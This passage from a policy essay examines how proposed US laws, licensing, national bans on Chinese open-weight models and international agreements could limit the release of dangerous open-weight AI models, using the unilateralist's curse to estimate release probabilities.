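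The SAFE AI Act bears most directly on AI that does research. Hashim and colleagues think its limits on capability growth and its requirements for human oversight would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would bind frontier companies, which have most of the computing power, but not someone with a downloaded model. It would also come slowly, because most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold in that time. The act's three sponsors are still asking for comments on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

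Some proposals don't work well for open-weight models. In July, two members of the House drafted an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would require top AI companies to be able to shut down their models on government orders (Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)). A company that publishes its weights cannot shut down the copies other people have downloaded. The rule would therefore either forbid the company to publish any model the bill covers or, if applied loosely, achieve nothing. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) writes that policy proposals often assume one company controls a product's distribution and everything that happens afterwards. He describes cases in California where open-source developers pointed out such mismatches and lawmakers changed the text without giving up its safety goals.

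A licensing law could also face a court challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech under the American constitution, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* once somebody else had published similar material, which suggests why a government would want the speech question settled early.

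#### The debate over a ban

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration considered ways to keep American companies from using Chinese models. These included limits on government purchasing, cybersecurity warnings and pressure from regulators, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In 2025, officials had examined putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology. Uko (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a complete ban might be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights.

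Mozilla wrote that by September Washington had debated a ban and "declined it". As of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over claims of copying American models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November, officials were discussing a milder rule that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

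The spread of these models is "a source of deep concern" within the government, according to the same report. Zhou describes the American response so far as a mix of technical defences against copying, bans on government purchasing, and efforts to strengthen American open-weight models.

These measures do little about the unilateralist's curse, though they may make sense as a response to worries about dependence on China. They mainly affect businesses that have customers and contracts. Those businesses are easy to find and unlikely to post a dangerous method. If Americans were 40% of the 5,000 holders and a ban made all of them delete their copies, there would still be a 98% chance that at least one of the other 3,000 would take a step at −3. Replacing Chinese weights with equally capable American ones wouldn't reduce the number of holders either, although American law could apply before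 the American weights were published.

A ban on open weights would also harm legitimate users a great deal. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models and 29% used only those. Seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, were Chinese models with open weights. Mozilla also describes farmers in East Africa who use a small model to diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. A rule that covered only models with dangerous abilities, rather than all open weights, would still allow small models like theirs.

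Even rules based on a model's abilities may take away more than their supporters expect. Masnick (2026) argues in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic's conditions for open models would ban everything that makes them good. He has a point about any rule that requires lasting control over a model, because people value open weights largely for the freedom to modify them and run them privately. Requiring tests before publication takes away much less of that freedom.

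### From holders to governments

If the United States forbids the release of a dangerous model and China allows the release of a similar one, people everywhere, including Americans, can download the Chinese model. National bans move the decision from developers to governments, but any one government can still make it for the whole world.

The smaller group is an improvement if its members judge carefully. When twelve developers decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes a model whose release is worth −2 is 24%. If two governments decided for all their developers and judged equally well, the chance would be 4.5%. If one government forbade the release and the other left the choice to its seven developers, the chance would be 15%. A national rule therefore helps a little even when other countries don't follow, and much more when the other main country does.

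But governments have motives besides the common good. A government may allow a risky release because it wants the world to depend on its companies, or because it thinks its rival will suffer more of the harm.

*Beyond the Binary* found no international consensus on open-weight models in July 2025. The declaration from that year's Paris AI summit endorsed open-source AI but did not address the most advanced models separately, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it.

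An agreement wouldn't need every country at first, because only a few have developers near the frontier. It would have to define the dangerous abilities and a common way to test for them, since a limit on computing power would miss efficient models. It would also have to cover modified models and small models trained to imitate large ones. The countries would have to protect unpublished weights from theft, because a stolen model does the same damage once somebody posts it. They would also need a way to add countries as training gets cheaper, or developers could move to wherever the rules don't apply.

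Breaches would be easier to detect than in an agreement about training, which companies can do in secret, because anyone can see a model on a public website. By then, though, thousands of people may have copied it, so the countries would need to tell each other about a release and finish the tests beforehand.
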